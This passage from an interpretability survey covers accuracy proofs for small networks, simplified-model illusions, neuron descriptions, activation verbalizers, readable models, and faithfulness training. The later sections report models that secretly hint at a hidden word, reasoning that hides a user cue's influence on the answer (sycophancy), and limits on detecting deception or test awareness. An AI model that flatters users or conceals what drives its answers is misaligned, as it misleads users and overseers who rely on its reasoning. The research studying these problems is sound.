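The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations.

A much shorter proof relies on the output being built from a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show that a network must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists, each containing only the original list's largest number, its last number and at most one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer at that position. For the list [10, 50, 30, 20], the simpler lists all contain 50 and end in 20. They include [50, 10, 10, 20] and [50, 30, 30, 20], but no list with both 10 and 30.

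There are about 87,000 ways to choose the largest, last and other number. The program also calculates each part of the network's contribution once and reuses it, so the whole proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, or 34 million, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. It still proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This bound is 4.6 percentage points below the network's actual accuracy because the program assumes the worst possible order for the numbers and counts a list as wrong if any of the simpler lists fails.

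| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The third proof uses more of what the researchers had learned. Since small numbers get little attention, it groups all those well below the largest and assumes the worst about them. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose that when the last number is 5, the first part adds 0 to the right answer's lead and the second adds 10, and that when the last number is 6, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0. The lead is always 10, but adding the worst case for each part gives 0. The averaging trick moves the second part's average contribution for each last number into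 the first part before finding the worst case, which gives the correct lead of 10.

The networks are the same in every row, and all four bounds are true. A bound of 70.2% means that accuracy is at least 70.2%, not that "it outputs the largest number" is wrong 30% of the time. A shorter proof leaves a wider range of possible accuracies, so it loses sharpness, in ExSum's sense. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses such proofs to grade mechanistic explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

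### Why the bounds get loose

How loose a bound is depends partly on how well the explanation fits the network. When Gross and colleagues compared networks using proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. For one type of proof, how closely attention followed the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

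The rest of the network's behaviour looks like noise, which is hard to bound. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and the size-based pattern in the result is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

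This gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a bound of the form

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\eta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound would be about 10 after ten layers. The real error might stay tiny, but proving that would require knowing why the errors cancel out.

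### Other networks and weaker guarantees

Researchers have since applied the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier work had described the middle layer's behavior only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, which let them bound the layer's error without running it on every input.

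Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and an average bound of 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others, so the average is misleading. They inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in specific ways. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

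An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer proof might have made better use of that explanation, so the result doesn't show that it was worthless. But the usual check, altering parts of the network and observing the effect, had not revealed the problem. That check gave similar results on a network for which the earlier explanation couldn't have been right.

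In all this work, someone had to devise a proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this using crosscoders, which re-express a network's activations in many layers as combinations of a few features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the errors are too large to prove anything useful about the whole model, but the bounds for a single layer are informative. The researchers also trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. With a moderate setting, keeping only that feature preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, up from 10%. With a stronger setting, the full reconstruction lost half its fidelity in the layer they examined, so a simpler description again matched the model less well.

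Another option is to prove less. A circuit is the part of a network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits that provably stay close to the full network on every image within a small distance of some chosen images. They compare these with circuits they checked only on samples.

| Images | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in proved circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time to find proved circuit |
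|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones, a small increase in exchange for a guarantee. The extra computing time was a bigger drawback than the extra size, since sampling found a circuit in less than a second. The guarantee also covers only a narrow region around each image, and the networks were small.

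Worst-case proofs have to treat small errors as if they all pushed in the same direction, so Gross and colleagues suggested estimating what typically happens instead. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for a network's average output by tracking approximate statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. However, these networks had random weights, and such a method might miss structure that a trained network has.

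Full explanations of trained networks remain rare, even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The largest that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to a report on *AlgZoo*. Hilton's talk about these networks, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), proposes the more modest target of estimating a network's error from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

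### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who study larger networks usually simplify them first and check that the simplified version still behaves like the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this check can mislead if it uses only inputs similar to the training data.

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. The researchers then simplified one attention layer in two ways. One method kept only the few directions in which the layer's internal representations varied most across 1,000 training strings. The other replaced each representation with the closest of a small set of typical ones.

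A simplified version of the network that used four directions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the network.

A third simplification, which made the layer attend only to the position with the highest weight, had the opposite problem. It matched the original on new patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those deeper strings, the original got about 75% of predictions right, and the simplified version did slightly better.

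The same kind of gap appeared in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go, counting only the characters that the original network got right. For words that had already appeared in the same function, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, and there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java.

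In the bracket networks, the simplified representations captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That was often enough for familiar strings, but new ones required finer distinctions. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, although a feature that rarely matters may be too weak for the simplification to keep. A description of a mechanism therefore also holds only for some inputs, and which ones depends on the data that researchers used to find it.

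To read features from language models, researchers often use a replacement network, which imitates part of the model using features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that swapping words for synonyms could change many of the most active features in five families of models. In their example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen culture switched to ones about workplace culture. Some of this instability can come from the model itself, since changing a single word changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21% of the time.

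### Describing single neurons

A sentence about one neuron is a much smaller explanation than an account of a whole network, but it still makes a claim about every text the model might read. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write such a sentence for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored the descriptions in three steps:

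1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 reads other passages with only the description to go on, and guesses how active the neuron is at each word.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but warned that even these could fail on unusual texts.

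In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of those high-scoring descriptions for two kinds of error. A description can predict an activation that doesn't happen, which lowers its precision, or miss one that does, which lowers its recall (the share of real activations it predicts).

A hypothetical neuron shows how these errors trade off. The test set contains the years 2000 to 2009 and ten words for periods of time. The neuron activates on "2000", "2001", "2002" and "millennium".

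| Description | Activations predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| Years from 2000 to 2003 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Years and periods of time | 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% |

The broadest description covers every activation, but most of the activations it predicts don't occur. Listing all four words would give perfect precision and recall, but a real neuron may respond to hundreds of unrelated words, too many for a short description.

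For the real neurons, average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, a higher GPT-4 score wasn't associated with better results.

The scoring method is partly responsible. Huang and colleagues explain that each score came from only ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. The score therefore barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad. Bills and colleagues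 record that Leo Gao had already noticed this problem during the original project.

Even an accurate description of when a neuron activates may not explain what it does. Huang and colleagues copied a neuron's activation from one input to another to see whether the model's output changed accordingly. If a neuron represents years, for example, copying its activation should affect how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no effect. Groups of neurons matched the descriptions better than single neurons, but most of that improvement also appeared with randomly chosen neurons. With 16 neurons, the combined score for precision and recall was 0.73 for neurons with similar descriptions and 0.69 for random ones.

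### Putting activations into words

Newer methods often describe a model's activations directly instead of labelling its neurons one by one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes several kinds of "activation verbalizer". Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation into the model while it processes a prompt and have the model describe it, with no extra training. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a model to answer questions about activations. Natural language autoencoders learn to turn an activation into text from which the activation can be reconstructed, so they don't need correct answers to train on.

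Some verbalizers work on more than one model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one decoder to describe activations from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families. The decoder performs competitively with models trained to explain only themselves, such as those Li and colleagues trained to describe their own features.

A verbalizer's description usually concerns one activation at one point in one text, so it is about as local as an explanation can be. But readers can easily take it as evidence of what the model does in general. It may not even be about the activation, because a verbalizer can often produce a plausible description by paraphrasing the text the model is processing. This objection is known as text inversion.

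*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test that partly answers this objection. The researchers took twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They used verbalizers trained on the original models, which had no secret word. The descriptions named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The user's message was the same for every secret word, so paraphrasing it couldn't have revealed the word. But the models' replies contained hints, and a verbalizer might have guessed the word from those.

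The verbalizers still worked after that change to the models, but they may not work after every kind of change. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that a verbalizer may need training on the same kind of data as the model it describes. That would be a serious limitation for an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned.

Africa (2026), in *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, argues that faithfulness is a property of a method and its data together. On this view, verbalizers are probably reliable for ordinary behaviour such as coding, where it is easy to generate many training examples. Good examples are much harder to produce for deception, or for a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Africa therefore considers verbalizers useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not yet for making the case that a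 model is safe.

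## Proposed ways out: simpler models, training and follow-up questions

The methods covered so far are attempts to describe an existing model in one short statement or summary. Developers can instead choose a model simple enough to read, or train a model so that short explanations fit it better. Readers can also ask for more than one statement.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin proposes using a readable model for every high-stakes decision instead of explaining a black box. The explanation then has perfect fidelity and full coverage, because it is the model. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features such as age or income.

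The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules are about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if it weren't secret, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. The organizers asked for a black box with an explanation, but Rudin reports that readable models did just as well.

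Rudin's explanation is that limited data often allow many different models to predict about equally well, and a large enough set of such models probably includes a simple one. That is a conjecture, and someone still has to find the simple model. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three rules, looks for the rule list that minimizes

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

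where $\lambda$ is the extra error the user will accept to remove one rule.

Suppose the lender's current model is always right about who will repay, and the score penalizes conditions instead of rules. "Approved if income is at least 40, otherwise denied" scores $0.04 + \lambda$ and the full model scores $3\lambda$, so the one-condition model has the lower score if $\lambda$ is above 0.02. If the lender adopts it, every applicant gets a perfect one-condition explanation. But the lender now also approves the 4% of applicants who are under 25, earn between 40 and 60 thousand and won't repay, so what would have been errors in the explanation are now errors in the decisions.

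How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets, but fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. XNNTab, a neural network designed to have interpretable features, came within 0.02 of the best black box on six of the seven. A review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks that found a limited loss of accuracy. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct tradeoff, although the supposedly interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain.

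That last result is less strange given how loosely researchers use "interpretable". In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, bases each prediction on the most similar training examples, so a complete description of the model includes the whole training set. The researchers compared these methods only with each other, so they didn't measure how much accuracy is lost relative to black boxes. They did find that methods that explicitly search for a small model took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

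### Language models with a readable last step

No known short list of rules can write an essay or recognize a bird. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photo with parts of training photos, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. The final sum is easy to understand, but a neural network still computes the similarities.

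Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, do something similar for text. They feed a trained language model's internal representations to a classic method such as k-nearest neighbours, which makes the prediction. The explanation is the set of training examples that decided the prediction. On two classification tasks, most results were not significantly different from the original model's, and some of the significant differences favoured the classic method.

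If a prediction depends on hundreds of examples, showing them all is faithful but overwhelming, and showing only a few leaves out part of the reason. Basing the prediction on just a few examples makes the explanation short and complete, but may lower accuracy. Su and colleagues describe this as a choice among performance, faithfulness and simplicity. The examples also don't explain why the language model represents them as similar.

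The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it passes its internal state through a layer of concepts before choosing each word. The score $\ell_y$ for a possible next word $y$ is exactly

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

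where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Some concepts have human-readable labels, from a library of more than 33,000 that the company built for training. The model learns the others without labels.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models on average, although those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and found that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction didn't grow with scale, which is good evidence against a steep loss of capability. The approach also required labelling more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text.

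The equation accounts for every score, but people may not be able to understand much of it, because the unlabelled concepts learn during training to capture whatever the labelled ones miss. The researchers' measure of how much of a prediction passes through concepts counts both kinds, so a high value doesn't mean that people can understand most of the prediction. Labels can also be incomplete. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same compromise in other models, where designers add a second, unlabelled path because forcing every prediction through labelled concepts hurts performance.

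Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. The equation is also local, since it shows which concepts raised the score of one word in one text. Predicting what the model will write elsewhere requires knowing when each concept becomes active, and the layers that determine this are as opaque as in any other language model.

### Training a model to fit short explanations

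Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, keep the neural network but penalize it during training if a linear model can't match it locally. For each training input $x$, they sample $m$ nearby points $x'_j$, fit the best linear model $g_x$ to the network's outputs there, and minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j) - g_x(x'_j)\big)^2$$

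where $f$ is the network and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting a linear model at every step is slow when there are many features, so they also tried a cheaper version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

The table shows mean squared errors on new data for five of their datasets, using the full penalty. LIME's error is the gap between its explanation and the network near each input.

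| Dataset | Network's error, normal | With penalty | LIME's error, normal | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Song release years | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

LIME's explanations became much more faithful, and the networks stayed about as accurate or improved slightly. The explanations could also become shorter. For one house, the penalty that takes less computation reduced the number of non-zero coefficients from 11 to 7 and LIME's error from 1.15 to 0.02. This improvement came from changing the network, so no explanation method could have achieved it on the original network.

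These neighbourhoods were small, with each feature typically changed by a tenth of its normal spread. In a workshop paper with the same title, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) report that LIME's error on the housing data rose only slightly as they widened the test region, so the benefit extends beyond the immediate surroundings of each input.

A model trained to suit one kind of explanation may not suit another. Plumb and colleagues point out that LIME explains even small decision trees badly. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) adds two penalties to get networks that small trees can match. One pushes most of the network's weights towards zero, so that each unit depends on few features, as a test in a tree does. The other discourages units from all relying on the same features.

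An earlier method, tree regularization, directly penalizes the average number of tests on a path through the extracted tree. This number doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so the method has to train a second network to estimate it. Schaaf and colleagues found tree regularization 30 to 70 times slower than their own method, and they got usable results from it on only three datasets.

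They also trained ten networks from different random starting weights at each of several penalty strengths, and extracted a tree from each. The last column gives the share of test examples on which all ten trees agreed.

| Dataset | Average tests per path | Fidelity | All ten trees agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 39 | 95% | 92% |
| Adult income | 16 | 98% | 88% |
| Adult income | 1.7 | 100% | 82% |
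| Titanic survival | 7.9 | 91% | 100% |
| Titanic survival | 4.7 | 93% | 100% |
| Titanic survival | 2.4 | 98% | 70% |

Shorter trees were more faithful here, the reverse of the usual pattern, because stronger penalties produced simpler networks. But the networks also became less alike. The shortest Adult trees had about 100% fidelity, so where they disagreed, the networks must mostly have disagreed too. For nearly a fifth of people, the predicted income depended on the random starting weights, so the rule each network followed was partly arbitrary.

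A penalty can also remove behaviour that someone wanted to find or keep. If it made the lender's model ignore age, the one-condition income rule would explain the new model perfectly. An auditor worried about age discrimination might welcome this change, but it would not explain the old model.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to language models' written reasoning. They reward reasoning that lets a second language model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a related question. In the main version, the related question is the same one without a misleading hint:

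1. Add a cue to a two-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
2. Record the model's reasoning and answer with the cue, and its answer without it.
3. Show the simulator the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue.
4. If it predicts wrongly, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator gets it right.
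5. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and says they think it wasn't. After training, the model writes in its reasoning that it would normally call this unacceptable but will adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. The user's opinion still changes the answer, but a reader can now see that it does.

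Hase and Potts score the simulator by combining how often it detects that a cue changed the answer with how often it avoids false alarms. On four datasets, this score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A simulator that was given the answers but not the reasoning did about as well as before, so the training had changed the explanations and left the pattern of answers largely unchanged.

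They also tried more varied follow-ups, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. These follow-ups are closer to the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Mayne and colleagues, and the gains were only about two points. On two of four datasets, the improvement came from the answers becoming easier to predict, with no extra help from the reasoning. There was no gain on a fifth dataset, a broad test of knowledge.

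The training can change the explanation, the behaviour or both, depending partly on the reward. Hase and Potts give extra weight to cases where the reasoning corrects a wrong prediction, which mostly happen when a cue has changed the answer. They found that too much weight can make the model follow cues more often. A developer who checks only whether the explanations have improved could miss this. Training also usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

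Vague reasoning shouldn't earn much of this extra reward. The simulator has to choose a definite answer, and "I considered several factors" gives it no reason to change its default guess. For the varied follow-ups, Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the simulator and the model initially disagreed, which makes the default guess less useful. But vague reasoning can still earn the ordinary reward whenever that guess is right. With the training cues, gpt-oss-120b changed its answer on only 35% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so it would often earn the ordinary reward without mentioning the cue.

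A more likely shortcut is to be specific about only one change. "Without your opinion I would have said yes" earns full reward on the donut question. This explanation has high sharpness and is useful for detecting flattery, but its region is tiny and it gives the reader no general principle for the next question.

The skill transferred to new cues and subjects. After training on MMLU questions, a smaller model's score rose from 25 to 72 on medical exam questions and from 55 to 90 on science questions. It did not transfer between cues and the more varied follow-ups. Cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, were also difficult. Even when Hase and Potts trained a model on these cues, its score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57.

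Their experiment most relevant to breadth reversed the setup, putting the cue in the follow-up instead of the first question. The model had to explain how a cue would affect it without knowing which cue was coming, so it could only guess. If it discussed a comment in the answer key and the follow-up mentioned a professor, its reasoning was no help. Training can make a model more likely to disclose an influence that is present, but a short explanation can't cover every influence that might appear later.

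### Asking follow-up questions

If a model can't predict what a reader will need, the reader can ask follow-up questions. Each answer can then be narrow, because many answers together cover a broader range of cases.

In the user study by Plumb and colleagues, participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by adjusting one feature at a time, and they got a new local explanation after every change. They needed 8.0 steps on average with the specially trained network and 11.5 with an ordinary one. Of the 54 participants, 28 found the specially trained network's explanations more useful and 11 preferred the ordinary network's. Some of those 11 seem to have liked the ordinary network because its predictions jumped unpredictably and sometimes landed on the target.

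Participants didn't get much faster over five rounds, so there is no sign that seeing many local explanations gave them a general understanding. But the researchers had hidden the features' names and kept the sessions short partly to prevent such learning, so this is weak evidence about what people would learn from longer use.

Participants in that study clicked buttons rather than holding a conversation. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues comes closest to testing dialogue. In it, practice with a chatbot helped people recognize when an explanation couldn't answer their question. Neither study tested whether people can build an accurate picture of a language model by questioning it about itself.

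With the loan model, a reader could ask about one imaginary applicant at a time and halve the range of possible thresholds with each question. Finding the two income thresholds to the nearest thousand would take about seven questions each, and finding the age limit about six more. These twenty or so questions are manageable only if the reader already suspects that age matters and that there is a single cut-off. Someone who asks only about 40-year-olds won't discover the rule for young applicants.

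Software can answer each question exactly by running the model on the imaginary applicant. A language model that instead predicts the model's output can make mistakes. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12%.

The answers may also conflict. Hase and Potts cite work from 2019 in which a model gave two contradictory explanations after an inconsequential change to the prompt. They also describe a later method that trains a model on reasoning consistent with its earlier explanations. But consistent explanations can still be wrong. For example, a lender's model could state in every reply that age is irrelevant even though age affects its decisions.

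Asking follow-up questions can even hide this problem. When Limpijankit and colleagues gave a model its original explanation along with a follow-up question, its medical advice matched the explanation every time, although it often hadn't before. A reader who asks follow-up questions in the same conversation may therefore see consistency that would disappear in a new one. To check, the reader has to ask the model about the same case in a new conversation, and repeat this for every answer that matters.
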